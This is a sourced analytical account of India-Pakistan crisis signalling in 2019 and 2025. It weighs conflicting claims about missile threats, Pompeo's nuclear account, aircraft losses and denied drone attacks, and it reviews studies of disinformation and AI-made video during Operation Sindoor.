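The News' *How Pak-India war was prevented after Pakistan counter strike, Abhinandan capture* (2025) describes Pakistan's preparations, relying on unnamed Pakistani sources. They said a senior general told the army chief, Qamar Javed Bajwa, that India had decided to attack Pakistani airbases with BrahMos cruise missiles. Bajwa then ordered the head of the Strategic Plans Division to prepare missiles with conventional warheads for use against the Indian air force stations at Bhuj, Nalia, Pathankot, Halwara and Awantipora. When General Joseph Votel of US Central Command called, Bajwa told him that Pakistan would fire two missiles for each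 Indian one. Pakistan expected the attack at 9 p.m., but it did not come, and the sources concluded that India had "got the message and backed off".

Later that evening, a Pakistani foreign ministry official summoned Bisaria's deputy, Gaurav Ahluwalia, and told him that Pakistan had credible information about nine missiles. At around midnight, Pakistan's high commissioner to India, who was back in Islamabad, called Bisaria in New Delhi to say that Prime Minister Imran Khan wanted to talk to Modi. Bisaria checked and replied that Modi was not available at that hour, but that he himself could pass on any urgent message. He got no call back.

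Meanwhile, John Bolton, the US national security adviser, was on the phone to Doval. According to Bisaria, the American and British envoys in Delhi told India's foreign secretary overnight that Pakistan was ready to de-escalate and would return the pilot the next day.

On the afternoon of 28 February, Khan told parliament that there had been a threat of a missile attack the night before and that the army had stood ready to retaliate. He then sat down without mentioning the pilot. Bisaria, who was watching on television in Delhi, later heard that the foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, had to prompt Khan to announce the pilot's release.

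### Six, nine or twelve missiles

Pakistani sources circulated several more versions the following week. Dawn's *India plotted dangerous attack with Israeli help* (2019), The Express Tribune's *New Delhi ‘changed plan of a missile attack’ after warning* (2019) and ARY News' *India, Israel planned to attack Pakistan on February 27* all relied on unnamed sources. ARY News' *Pakistan warned India of launching nine missiles over any misadventure* reports the version that Asad Umar, a member of Khan's cabinet, later gave on television.

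The figure of twelve comes from Modi. At an election rally in Gujarat on 21 April, he said a senior American official had reported that "Modi has kept ready 12 missiles" and might attack. He said Pakistan had then announced the pilot's return, and that otherwise it would have been a *qatal ki raat*, a night of murder. According to NDTV's *Qatal Ki Raat* (2019), he added, "This was said by America, I have nothing to say about this now." The Wire pointed out that no American official had publicly said this. When reporters asked India's foreign ministry to explain, its spokesman called the matter "operational details" and referred them to other ministries.

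| Who made the claim | What India had ready or planned | Pakistan's threatened or prepared reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistani minister, to Reuters (VOA) | Six missiles | Three for each one fired |
| Pakistani army message (Bisaria) | Nine missiles | Not given |
| Modi, quoting an unnamed American (NDTV) | Twelve missiles | Not given |
| Asad Umar (ARY News) | Three missiles in Rajasthan | Nine missiles |
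| Unnamed sources (The Express Tribune) | Missile attack on six or seven places | Three times as heavy |
| Unnamed sources (ARY News) | Missile attack on eight places | Eight or nine targets |
| Unnamed sources (The News) | BrahMos attack on airbases, number not given | Two for each one fired, five targets |

Some of these figures conflict less than they seem to, because some count missiles and others count targets. Six missiles could easily mean six or seven targets. The army's message refers to nine Indian missiles, while Umar's story refers to nine Pakistani ones, so someone may have confused the threat with the reply. If so, it happened early, because Pakistan gave India the figure of nine that same night. Bisaria's deputy heard it, which makes nine the best-attested number for what Pakistan claimed at the time, though not good evidence of what India had.

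The stories in the Pakistani press should not count as separate confirmations. Dawn and The Express Tribune both published on 5 March, after government sources gave briefings the day before. Bisaria says the missile story came out at a military briefing on 4 March, "with some embellishments". Dawn and ARY News reported, without giving evidence, that Israel had helped to plan the attack. According to Morning Star's *Pakistan alleges to foil missile attack planned by India and Israel*, Qureshi made the same claim on the record. He said "our intelligence was confirmed" but did not say how.

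The accounts are also vague about whether India had readied any missiles. Reuters reported a threat, which India could have made without moving a launcher out of its garrison. According to Bisaria, Janjua said the missiles were pointed at Pakistan. The former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood (2026) writes in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that she said at the same meeting that India had moved a missile unit closer to the border. None of these accounts includes a satellite image, an intercepted order or the name of a unit.

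Indian officials denied the story. On 28 February, government sources told reporters that it was "manufactured news" and part of a Pakistani "war psychosis". In March, an official told Reuters that India was not aware of any missile threat issued to Pakistan. Modi's speech at a rally in April was hard to reconcile with both denials. Lewis reads Modi as insisting that the threat was real, but Modi was less direct. He took credit for what the threat had achieved but attributed the claim that the missiles existed to an unnamed American.

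### Pompeo's account

Reuters found no suggestion that the missiles were anything but conventional. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, made a much graver claim in his memoir *Never Give an Inch* (2023). Gulf Today's *Pompeo says US averted nuclear war between India Pakistan* (2023) reports that an urgent call from a senior Indian official woke him in Hanoi, where he and Bolton were for President Trump's summit with Kim Jong Un.

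The Wire (2023) quotes Pompeo's account at length. The caller believed that Pakistan had begun to prepare its nuclear weapons for a strike, and said India was considering an escalation of its own. Pompeo asked him to do nothing while the Americans sorted things out. Pompeo then reached Bajwa, who said this was not true and that he believed India was preparing its own nuclear weapons for deployment. Pompeo writes that American officials took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. The Friday Times quotes his claim that "no other nation could have done what we did that night."

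It is not clear who called Pompeo. He describes the caller as his Indian counterpart and as "him", but his counterpart was Sushma Swaraj, a woman. The State Department said in March 2019 that Pompeo had spoken to both Swaraj and Doval. Doval is therefore the more likely caller.

India's foreign ministry had not commented when The Wire reported on Pompeo's book. Swaraj's successor, S. Jaishankar, publicly deplored a rude description of her, but The Wire quotes nothing from him about the nuclear claim. Bisaria thinks Pompeo "overstated the case" about both the danger and the American role in ending it. Sood allows for some exaggeration but considers American intervention critical. On the Pakistani side, Pompeo is the only source for Bajwa's denial. The sources for The News' 2025 article described that night in detail but mentioned only conventional warheads.

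Bolton took part in the same effort and remembered it quite differently. ThePrint's *India-Pakistan Balakot tensions were never really a crisis 'in substance'* quotes his memoir, in which the acting defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked to speak to him and Pompeo about a "ballooning crisis". Bolton wrote that it passed after hours of calls, "perhaps because, in substance, there never really had been one", though he still thought it unwise to ignore two nuclear powers when they "spin up their military capabilities". His account confirms the hours of urgent calls but not that anyone was preparing a nuclear weapon. As national security adviser, he would probably have remembered such preparations.

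There is no strong reason to doubt Pompeo's account of what officials told him by telephone. But he did not see what was happening at Pakistani or Indian bases, and he admits he does not know precisely how close the two countries came to nuclear war. He also had reason to tell the story dramatically, since commentators saw him as a likely presidential candidate when his book appeared. The officials who called him had reason to stress the nuclear danger because, as Sood points out, doing so guaranteed Washington's attention, whether or not the readiness of any weapon had changed.

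Pompeo's caller may still have sincerely believed that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons. If The News is right, Bajwa gave his order for conventional missiles to the SPD, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. An Indian analyst who learned that the SPD was preparing missiles would have had good reason to fear that the warheads were nuclear, and Bajwa could have truthfully told Pompeo that they were not. No source makes this connection, so it is only a possible explanation, but it would reconcile the two accounts.

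### A real plan or a bluff

The best evidence that India was serious comes from outside Pakistan. A Western diplomat in New Delhi and officials in Washington told Reuters that the Americans were seeking the pilot's quick release and India's assurance that it would pull back from its threat to fire. The Americans apparently believed that India had made such a threat. India's foreign secretary had also told the United States and Britain that India would escalate if Pakistan harmed Varthaman, and Bisaria credits the outcome to "a credible resolve to escalate the crisis".

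The Western diplomat in Islamabad who confirmed the six missiles may have been repeating what Pakistan had said, since Janjua had briefed three Western ambassadors that afternoon. That would make the confirmation weaker evidence. The different number, six instead of nine, counts a little against this explanation.

There is also decent evidence that India was bluffing. It had closed part of its airspace after the morning's air battle but reopened it later that day, which Bisaria describes as a signal that the air hostilities were over. A government about to start an exchange of missiles would more likely have kept the airspace closed. India did not fire at nine o'clock, although Pakistan had not yet announced that it would give up the pilot. Indian officials also spent the next day denying the threat, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted it to be believed.

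Bisaria consistently attributes the claim about the nine missiles to Pakistan, and neither confirms nor denies that India had readied them.

India most likely made a real threat with a condition attached, telling the Americans and the British what would happen if the pilot came to harm. Pakistan kept him safe, so nobody found out whether India would have fired. Modi may not have known himself, since a leader can order missiles made ready to strengthen a threat or keep an option open without having decided to use them. It remains unclear whether any launcher moved.

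### What a missile unit's movement would have shown

If Pakistan did see an Indian missile launcher move, it could not have told from the movement alone whether India planned to fire or was bluffing. Launchers had to leave their garrison and drive to a firing position before an attack, but India also had good reason to move them as a bluff, because a threat is more convincing when the other side can see preparations.

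Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose a Pakistani analyst starts the evening thinking it equally likely that India is doing nothing unusual, bluffing or preparing to fire. He expects to see launchers moving nine times out of ten if India is either bluffing or preparing to fire, and one time in ten if it is doing nothing unusual. When he sees them move, the chances of a bluff and of a real attack each rise from 33 to 47 per cent. He is right to be more alarmed, but the movement does not help him tell a bluff from preparations to fire. Better cameras would not help him much, because they would only make him surer that the launchers have moved.

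He would also want to know what the missiles carried. Sood uses India's Prithvi family as an example. By 2019 the Prithvi I, with a range of 150 kilometres, carried only conventional warheads, while the longer-range Prithvi II and III belonged to the forces that handle India's nuclear missiles. India had announced this division in 2013, but Pakistan would have had to identify the variant correctly and then trust the announcement. A move towards the border would fit the short-range conventional missile best, since the Prithvi II can reach 350 kilometres and can be fired from farther back. That inference is reasonable, but a general with only minutes between launch and impact would not want to risk an airbase on it. If the missiles were BrahMos, as The News reported, the nuclear worry should have been smaller.

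Pakistan's preparations would have been at least as hard for India to interpret. Pakistani commanders seem aware of the problem. In May 2025, according to War on the Rocks, Pakistan held back its dual-capable Babur cruise missile because firing it might have looked like a step towards nuclear use.

### How the pilot's release ended the crisis

India had made the pilot's return its main public demand, and Sood notes that this was easy for Pakistan to grant. Khan could call the release a "peace gesture", and Modi could say he had forced it. The release also removed India's stated reason for escalating. Varthaman crossed the border at about 9 p.m. on 1 March, and by 5 March Bisaria's colleagues in Delhi thought the crisis was winding down.

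Accounts differ on when Pakistan decided to release the pilot, which affects how much of the decision can be attributed to the missile threats. According to Bisaria, the American and British envoys promised the release during the night, while Pakistan still expected an attack. The News puts the decision on the following morning, hours after the expected attack had not come. It reports that two friendly countries telephoned Bajwa and advised him to calm things down, he suggested releasing the pilot, and Khan agreed. Trump told reporters in Hanoi that morning that he hoped the fighting was ending. Hanoi is two hours ahead of Islamabad, so his remark fits Bisaria's timing better, though the Americans could have known which way Pakistan was leaning before Khan formally agreed.

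Other governments also applied pressure. The crown prince of Abu Dhabi spoke to both prime ministers, Saudi Arabia sent messages, and the Pakistani minister who talked to Reuters said that China had intervened. Pakistan may also have seen little use in keeping a prisoner whose capture had already given it a public victory.

Each government could nevertheless conclude that its own threat had worked. India had threatened to fire missiles, and its pilot was home within three days, while Pakistan had threatened to fire back two or three times as many, and no missile came. Kidwai, the former SPD head, said Pakistan's response had "restored strategic stability" and allowed no "new normal". Sood finds this much too optimistic because it ignores how strongly the coming election pushed Modi towards force. The Indian account has the same weakness, because in both cases the desired result followed a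 threat, and neither side knows what the other would have done without it.

This uncertainty bears on a wider argument about how dangerous these crises are. Sood believes that Indian and Pakistani leaders have "rather adeptly managed and contained escalation". *Dangerous myth of the nuclear bluff* (2026), a Pakistani reply in The News to related Carnegie work, objects to dismissing nuclear signals as noise and to taking the absence of ultimatums as a sign that the risk is overstated. The night of 27 February is consistent with both views, since no missiles were fired and nobody can show why. Joshua White, a former White House official, told Reuters that neither country can easily control a crisis when such basic facts and intentions are still a mystery.

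Pakistan had also learned that raising an alarm could get Washington to intervene within hours, and in mid-April it raised another. Its foreign ministry summoned Western diplomats and told them that more Indian attacks were imminent. According to Bisaria, the diplomats thought that Pakistan was genuinely frightened but that it also saw some use in false alarms, and their governments did not raise the warning with India, so it would have gone no further than Islamabad even if it had been true.

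## Aircraft losses and denied drone attacks, 7–9 May 2025

The air battle of 7 May 2025 began within hours of India's first strikes. N1's *Indija nakon zračnih sukoba s Pakistanom 2025. ima tri Rafalea manje*, a Croatian report based on Middle East Eye, says 72 Indian and 42 Pakistani aircraft fought for about 50 minutes. No crewed aircraft was reported to have crossed into the other country's airspace. Pilots fired at aircraft too far away to see, and any jet they hit came down on its own side, so each air force could count its own losses exactly but had to estimate the enemy's.

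Pakistan said the same day that it had shot down five Indian jets. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, Pakistan listed three Rafales (French fighters, among India's most advanced), a MiG-29 and an Su-30. By 15 May Pakistan had raised its claim to six, five of them over Indian-administered Kashmir and one over the Indian state of Punjab. India neither confirmed nor denied losing any.

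### Counting the Indian wrecks

The best early evidence came from a Washington Post review, reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2025). The Post's reporters examined more than a dozen images and videos and, with help from a former bomb-disposal technician, found debris consistent with a Rafale and a Mirage 2000. According to Clary's paper for the Stimson Center, the Post found three crash sites, two in Indian-administered Kashmir and one in Punjab. Pakistan flies neither type of jet, and India has never said that any of the wrecks was Pakistani.

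Four local government sources in Indian-administered Kashmir told Reuters that three fighters had crashed there, according to TRT World's *Indian air force says losses are part of combat*. Two US officials also told Reuters, in a report carried by the Daily Times, that a Chinese-made Pakistani jet had shot down at least two Indian aircraft. In July 2025 the head of the French air force, General Jérôme Bellanger, said he had seen evidence of three losses: a Rafale, an Su-30 and a Mirage 2000. DNA India's *Did India lose Rafale fighter jets in Operation Sindoor?* quotes him from an Associated Press report. His statement is especially credible on the Rafale because France builds and exports the jet and had good reason to prefer that none had been lost.

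These counts overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. If Reuters' sources were right about three crashes in Kashmir, the Punjab site is a fourth. Clary also mentions a video of another alleged crash site and concludes that evidence exists for up to four crashes.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the number of reports suggests, because many accounts use the same photograph of a tail fin marked "BS001" and "Rafale". Software that scored a claim by the number of outlets repeating it would count this photograph many times. The BBC's fact-checking team found no older copy of the picture, which makes a recycled photograph unlikely. The same team traced three clips to a field near Bathinda, in Punjab, where troops were collecting debris. Dawn, relaying the BBC's work, quotes a former British officer who thought the wreckage was a French air-to-air missile of a type that both the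 Rafale and the Mirage 2000 carry. Missile wreckage, like the American fragment that India displayed in 2019, does not show that a jet crashed.

Pakistan's first list also did not include a Mirage 2000. If the Post and Bellanger identified that aircraft correctly, Pakistan either missed one of its own victories at first or mistook the type.

It is also hard to tell from debris what brought a jet down. The Aviationist (2025) considered two Chinese-made weapons that Pakistan uses, the ground-launched HQ-9 and the air-launched PL-15E. Photographs of PL-15E debris in Punjab supported the PL-15E explanation. The Indian air force denied that any PL-15 had hit its target and pointed to unexploded ones on Indian soil, which prove that some missed. A retired Indian general thought the HQ-9 was the more likely cause of any losses. Clary does not rule out friendly fire, noting that India shot down its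 own helicopter in 2019.

### What India has admitted

On 11 May, the day after the ceasefire, Air Marshal A.K. Bharti told reporters that "losses are a part of combat" and that all Indian pilots were home. General Anil Chauhan, the country's most senior officer, later confirmed that India had lost aircraft, and said that the reasons for the losses and the forces' response mattered most. Mint's *World Air Forces Directory India Rafale* names the defence attaché in Indonesia and the defence secretary, R.K. Singh, as two more officials who have acknowledged losses. None of them has given an official number or listed the types.

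Singh came closest to giving details. When an interviewer asked him in July 2025 about the loss of Rafales, he objected to the plural and said, "I can assure you that is absolutely not correct." His answer is consistent with the loss of one Rafale or none. Defence officials have consistently denied losing any Rafales in combat, according to Business Today's *Fresh blow to Pakistan's Rafale claim*.

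That article treats a maintenance tender of June 2026 as support for the denial, because it covers all 36 Rafales that India bought. India TV's *Pakistan's Rafale claim debunked again* gives the arithmetic behind the document. It assumes 150 flying hours a year for each jet over a period of five months:

36 × 150 × 5/12 = 2,250 hours

An official could have worked that out from the original purchase contract without counting the jets, so the tender is weak evidence that all 36 survive.

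Pakistani newspapers have cited an equally weak number. In November 2026 the aviation publication FlightGlobal listed 32 active Indian Rafales in its yearly directory, down from 35 the year before. The Express Tribune's *UK magazine listing points to loss of four Indian Rafales* (2026) subtracts 32 from 36 to get four losses. But Cirium, which compiles the data, relies on public sightings and flight tracking and may drop a jet that has spent a year under repair unseen, so a Rafale missing from the list may not have been destroyed in May 2025. The directory is also wrong, or at least out of date, elsewhere. It lists 263 Indian Su-30s, though India received 272 and has reportedly lost 14 in crashes, which would leave 258.

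Narmdeshwar Tiwari, who was vice chief of the Indian air force during the conflict, called the Rafale figure "patently false". He said that jets whose tail numbers had circulated online as destroyed had since flown in exercises. That refutes some of the online claims, but a dated picture of BS001 in flight would be a more direct response to the debris photograph.

### The claims keep growing

In August 2026, Pakistan raised the number of Indian aircraft it claims to have shot down to eight. The Tribune's *Pakistan claims it shot down 8 Indian aircraft during Operation Sindoor* reports that the military's spokesman posted the figure two days after the Discovery channel released a documentary about the conflict. He said the documentary portrayed Pakistan as decisively defeated. Indian sources called the figure preposterous, and the article mentions no new wreckage or imagery to support it.

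India's count of Pakistani losses has also grown. At one point its air force claimed five fighters of the F-16 and JF-17 classes and one large surveillance aircraft. In October 2025 the air chief, A.P. Singh, spoke of at least a dozen aircraft "destroyed or damaged". On the first anniversary Bharti dropped "damaged" and said India had destroyed 13, on the ground or in the air, one of them more than 300 kilometres away, according to Business Standard's *We destroyed 13 Pakistani aircraft, struck 11 airfields*. A defence ministry report then put the long-range kill at 314 kilometres and called it a world record, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). When reporters at the anniversary briefing asked about India's own losses, Bharti replied that Pakistan had damaged no military infrastructure and no civilian structure, but his answer, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *9 terror camps, 11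 airfields, 13 aircraft*, did not mention aircraft.

Bharti said the proof was there for everyone to see. The public can see hangars that India hit on 10 May, but Clary, writing later that month, found no clear evidence of aircraft destroyed inside them. Debris in Pakistan looks like parts of interceptors from the S-400, India's Russian-made air defence system, so India probably fired some into Pakistani airspace. Some Indian journalists close to the government describe minimal use of the system, while others describe more than ten firings and at least one hit. As in 2019, any wreckage in Pakistan would be out of India's reach, which is a reason not to dismiss India's claim. But pictures of Indian wrecks were online within hours, and half a dozen Pakistani wrecks should have been hard to hide completely.

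FlightGlobal's directory also lowered its count of Pakistan's Erieye airborne radar planes from nine to seven. Anyone who takes the missing Rafales as proof of Pakistan's account should also take the missing Erieyes as proof of India's. The directory gives no cause for either change.

President Trump has also given figures, which reached 11 jets in July 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Claims 11 Jets Were Downed in India-Pakistan Conflict Last Year* (2026), he did not specify which country had lost them. His number therefore cannot support either side's account.

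| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| India lost at least two jets on 7 May | Very strong | Debris of two types that only India flies (Stars and Stripes); US officials; India admits losses |
| One of them was a Rafale | Strong | Marked tail fin; the French air chief (DNA India) |
| India lost three | Likely | Three crash sites; the French air chief |
| India lost four | Possible | Needs Reuters' local sources (TRT World) to be right, plus the Punjab site |
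| India lost six | Unproven | Pakistan's word for the last two |
| India lost eight | Unsupported | A new number without new evidence (The Tribune) |
| India lost no Rafale | Weak | The tender is a planning document (India TV) |
| Pakistan lost six aircraft in the air | Unproven | Plausible, but no public wreckage |
| Pakistan lost 13 in the air and on the ground | Unproven | Damaged hangars, no clear sign of aircraft inside (Stimson Center) |

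India's restraint probably contributed to its losses. On 7 May it targeted only alleged militant sites and left Pakistan's air defences alone, because attacking them might have killed soldiers and looked like the start of a wider war. Clary suggests this choice may have exposed the Indian jets.

He also thinks the fighting could have ended that day, because India had carried out its punishment and Pakistan had shown that it could inflict losses in return. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that this was not enough to deter the next attack. India's silence must have given them less reason to stop, because it left Pakistan's victory unacknowledged.

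### The drone attacks that Pakistan denied

The daylight hours of 7 May were fairly quiet. India said that Pakistan sent drones and missiles against fifteen places in northern and western India that night. Pakistan's military spokesmen denied this, as well as the similar attacks that India reported the following night, and they kept up the denials until the last night of the conflict.

Videos, witnesses and debris leave no doubt that Indian air defences fired on both nights. But Clary found no pictures of drone wreckage in India from the mornings of 8 or 9 May, and the gunfire shows only that the gunners thought they had a target. Indian air defences had misidentified a target before, as with the helicopter at Budgam. Still, India reported several hundred intrusions and named one of the drone models, the Turkish-made Songar. A false alarm on that scale, over two nights and in so many places,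 is much less plausible than a drone attack, so Pakistan's denial was almost certainly untrue.

India's claim that Pakistan used missiles is more doubtful. Clary thinks it plausible that Pakistan fired no ballistic missiles before sundown on 9 May. Some of the "missile debris" in Indian reports from before that night looks like the remains of India's own interceptors.

The purpose of the drones was also unclear. On 9 May Indian officials thought that Pakistan was testing their air defences and gathering intelligence. Ten days later the Indian Express reported that most of the drones were "poor quality, basic" machines, which perhaps served as flying chaff. Chaff is the foil that aircraft scatter to fill an enemy's radar screen with false echoes. Cheap drones also create false targets, and they can lead an air-defence operator to reveal where his battery is if he switches on a radar or fires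 at one of them. He has to decide which of many tracks carries a warhead or a camera. According to the report, Pakistan had hidden armed and surveillance drones among the cheap ones. India could therefore have been facing reconnaissance, a failed attack, or a mix of the two.

India responded on the morning of 8 May by attacking air defence sites at several places in Pakistan with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones, which home in on radars and other targets and explode on them. It said it had "neutralised" a radar at Lahore. Officials in Delhi tried to make the response sound limited by describing it as "in the same domain, with the same intensity" as Pakistan's attack.

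Pakistanis who believed the army's spokesmen could not see India's latest attack as a response, because the spokesmen said Pakistan had launched nothing overnight. By the army's account, India had bombed Pakistan on 7 May, Pakistan had only defended itself, and now India was attacking again, this time in Karachi and Lahore, the country's two largest cities. Pakistan's chief military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Although India said Pakistan had attacked overnight, Clary reports that some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that day that their government should have hit back the night before, and that holding off had only invited more aggression.

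Even a Pakistani who believed India about the drones had grounds for alarm. The fifteen places India said had been attacked were mostly smaller cities, so a strike on Lahore or Karachi was a severe response. Destroying radars also made a larger air raid safer for Indian pilots, which the Indian air force would have wanted even more if it had just lost several jets. Pakistan's military admitted that four soldiers were wounded and that equipment suffered "partial damage", which gives some support to India's claim about the radar.

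On the night of 8–9 May, Pakistan apparently sent drones again, and India said it had launched drones at four air defence sites and destroyed another radar. This second Indian attack left less evidence than the first.

The denial also meant that Pakistan's army still had to show its own public that it would retaliate. On the evening of 9 May, its spokesman rejected calls to de-escalate, saying, "So far, we have been protecting ourselves," and promised a response at a time of Pakistan's choosing. Officially, Pakistan had not yet begun to retaliate, even after two nights of drone attacks on India. It is not known why Pakistan denied the attacks. Perhaps its commanders regarded the drones as probes and were saving the word "retaliation" for something larger, or they wanted foreign governments to keep seeing India as the only attacker.

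### The missiles that fell on Amritsar

At about 1:45 a.m. Pakistani time on 10 May, Pakistan's chief military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles that landed on its own territory, one at Adampur and five at Amritsar. There appears to be no evidence that this happened. Clary suggests that Pakistan may have wanted an excuse for the ballistic missiles it was about to fire, or may have detected signs of a coming Indian attack and misread them.

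The times do not fit the first explanation very well. India says that high-speed missiles began to arrive at its Punjab airbases after 1:40 a.m. Indian time, 35 minutes before the announcement, and Indian media reported the interception of a Pakistani missile near Sirsa more than an hour before that. If both reports are right, Pakistan started firing before the announcement, though the announcement might have served to justify the attack once it was under way. The timing fits the second explanation better, because India struck Nur Khan airbase about 45 minutes after the spokesman spoke. Pakistan could also have made a simpler mistake, though nobody has shown that it did. Its radar could have tracked Indian air defence missiles as they rose from Punjab and fell back on it.

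India knew that it had not bombed Amritsar, so its leaders had to conclude that Pakistan was either lying about missiles or badly confused about them. Both countries were preparing or firing real missiles at the time.

### Were only the publics misled?

A sceptic could argue that the false statements were aimed at television audiences and did not affect the people who made the decisions, since Pakistan's commanders knew whether they had launched drones and India's knew what they had shot at.

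The sceptic is probably right about the basic fact of the drone attacks, since the Pakistani army is very unlikely to have sent several hundred drones without its chiefs knowing. The argument is weaker for the aircraft. India knew how many jets it had lost, but Pakistan had to infer from a distance how many it had shot down. Its claim of six may be an honest overcount, like the F-16 that India thought it had shot down in 2019.

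Leaders could also know that an attack had taken place without knowing what it meant. Pakistan's leaders could know about their own drones and still wonder whether India was retaliating or clearing a path for its bombers. Indian leaders could see the drones and not know whether a bigger wave would follow. Clary thinks neither side could have been sure by 10 May whose turn it was to act.

There is little evidence of what people privately believed. Clary does not name the Pakistanis who complained on 8 May or say whether they held office. They may have believed the denial, or they may have known about the drones and thought them too weak to count as a response. Either way, they were pressing for stronger retaliation, and the government could not use the drone attacks to calm them after denying the attacks.

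McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, interviewed 30 experts and former diplomats and officers from the two countries for the British American Security Information Council, a think tank. She found that the two sides sincerely disagree about who started the crisis. Indians date its start to the killings at Pahalgam, and Pakistanis to the strikes of 7 May. Six interviewees argued that India might stage or exploit terrorist attacks as a pretext. Such people advise governments, but they made no decisions that week, and they spoke after both official versions were established. The interviews are therefore fair evidence of what informed people on each side believe, but poor evidence of what Pakistan's army chief thought on the morning of 8 May. Both sides have since put their versions into print. Pervaiz (2026), in *One Year After Pahalgam*, lists books and edited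 volumes from each, including one with a preface by Khalid Kidwai.

The governments could correct each other privately through the DGMO hotline, which connects the two armies' operations chiefs. India says it used the line on 7 May to tell Pakistan that its strikes were limited to terrorist sites and had avoided military ones. According to McClafferty, Pakistan regarded the strikes as escalation whatever their intent, so the message, if it arrived as India describes, did not have the effect India wanted. Clary's chronology has no hotline call on 8 or 9 May, when a private exchange about the drones would have been most useful. Pakistani officials gave conflicting accounts of other contacts. The foreign minister said that the two national security advisers were in touch, and the army then said there had been no direct talks.

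On 10 May Pakistan's operations chief tried the hotline at 9:15 a.m. Indian time, but his counterpart did not take the call because, India says, he was in meetings. The two reached a ceasefire at 3:30 p.m. An Indian journalist close to the government reports a short call in between, at 10:38 a.m., about Pakistani fears of an imminent attack on the port of Karachi. Clary is unsure about this call, which is missing from India's official timeline and may have involved a more junior officer. If it took place, Pakistan's army was privately worried about an attack that did not come, and was asking the Indian military, which alone could have told it that none was coming.

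## False reports and AI-made video during Operation Sindoor

Government spokesmen made some of the false claims of May 2025, but television channels, influencers and anonymous accounts in both countries made many more. They reported attacks, arrests and surrenders that never happened, usually using old footage and sometimes AI. Researchers at four organisations have since collected and counted this material, so the kinds of false claims are fairly clear, but it is much harder to tell how many people believed them or whether anyone with authority over weapons did.

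### What the studies counted

*Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025), published by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), a think tank in Washington, draws on 1,200 posts from several platforms. The researchers started from claims that fact-checkers had already debunked, and tracked keywords and hashtags in English, Hindi and Urdu. Of the 437 posts on X, 179 came from accounts with a blue check mark, and only 73, or one in six, carried a Community Note, a short correction that users write and X displays beneath the post. One AI-made image of a stadium in Rawalpindi, supposedly ruined by Indian strikes, drew 9.6 million views without a note.

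Because the researchers began with known falsehoods, their figures do not measure what share of all posts about the conflict was false. The one-in-six figure may overstate how often false posts on X got a note, since a claim that fact-checkers had exposed was probably more likely to get one than an unchecked claim. The researchers also write that users with blue check marks "drove the spread". Those users wrote 41 per cent of the posts, so this is true only if their posts reached far more people than the rest.

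*Missiles and misinformation* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation, covers only posts on X from 6 to 11 May. ISD analysts picked out false claims by hand, then used a monitoring tool to find the posts with the most engagement. This method works well for tracing how a successful falsehood spread, but it cannot show how common such posts were.

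ISD's examples show how erratic Community Notes could be. A post that passed off a plane crash in Philadelphia as an attack on Karachi got a note within 40 minutes. A montage from an official Pakistani government account, which included a clip from the video game Arma III, had no note for more than 20 hours and eventually drew 2.4 million views. An old photograph of a crashed Indian jet got a note within ten minutes, but the note had disappeared by 27 May without explanation.

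The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani group, published the most recent study, *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* by Khan, Khan and colleagues, in August 2026. It covers about 1,100 posts from six platforms, 275 of them on X. Its total is not comparable with CSOH's because it includes hate speech as well as false claims. The two studies also do not independently confirm each other, because CSOH supplied the foundation's data from India. Most of the posts came from Indian accounts, but that may partly reflect how each organisation collected its share.

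The foundation's researchers acknowledge other limits. They worked mainly in English and Urdu, could not see inside private groups on WhatsApp or Telegram, and did not try to measure how common disinformation was or how it affected public opinion. Total view counts can also mislead. One of their tables lists 17 YouTube channels with about 48.9 million views between them, but 48.5 million of those belong to a single channel run by a business coach. The other 16, which include several national news channels, have about 350,000 in total.

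### Old footage and AI

The Indian fact-checking site BOOM published 101 fact-checks in May, and 69 of them (68 per cent) concerned the conflict, according to its *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025). Old or unrelated material featured in 65 of the 101 fact-checks (64.4 per cent), and AI featured in 13.

BOOM does not say how many of its 69 fact-checks on the conflict involved old material or AI, but its totals give a minimum for the first and a maximum for the second. Only 32 fact-checks dealt with other subjects, so at least 33 of the 69 must have involved old material, even if all 32 others did. At most 13 of the 69 involved AI. Old material was therefore at least two and a half times as common as AI in these 69.

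These numbers cover only what one newsroom chose to check. Another fact-checker, Uzair Rizvi, had examined about 70 separate false posts by the end of 7 May, according to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*, and nobody working at that rate could check everything. BOOM may also have missed some AI-generated material, because a cloned voice is harder to detect than a recycled video, which a reverse image search often exposes within minutes. But the broad pattern is probably right, because Khan and colleagues at CSOH also found that recycled footage was the most common kind of falsehood on both sides.

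Old footage is quick to find and looks convincing because it shows real events. The BJP shared a montage that supposedly showed Indian strikes on Pakistan, but BOOM found that it showed Iranian missiles aimed at an Israeli airbase. A video supposedly showing damage at Nur Khan airbase came from the airport in Khartoum, and the word "Sudan" was visible on the tail of one of the planes.

A post with a false picture could still make a true claim. The German broadcaster DW checked a post, with more than 2 million views, claiming that Pakistan had shot down a Rafale and an Su-30 near Akhnur, in Indian-administered Kashmir. DW marked it false because two of its photographs were unrelated to the events of that night. ISD describes a similar post, with 611,300 views, that presented a MiG-29 that crashed in 2024 as a newly downed Rafale. Yet there is strong evidence that India did lose a Rafale on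 7 May. A reader who learned that the photograph was old could easily have concluded that the loss was invented too. Software that labelled posts true or false by checking their pictures would have made the same mistake.

### A false admission of two lost jets

On 8 May a video began to spread that appeared to show Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, Pakistan's chief military spokesman, admitting the loss of two JF-17 fighters. It was a *deepfake*, which is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.

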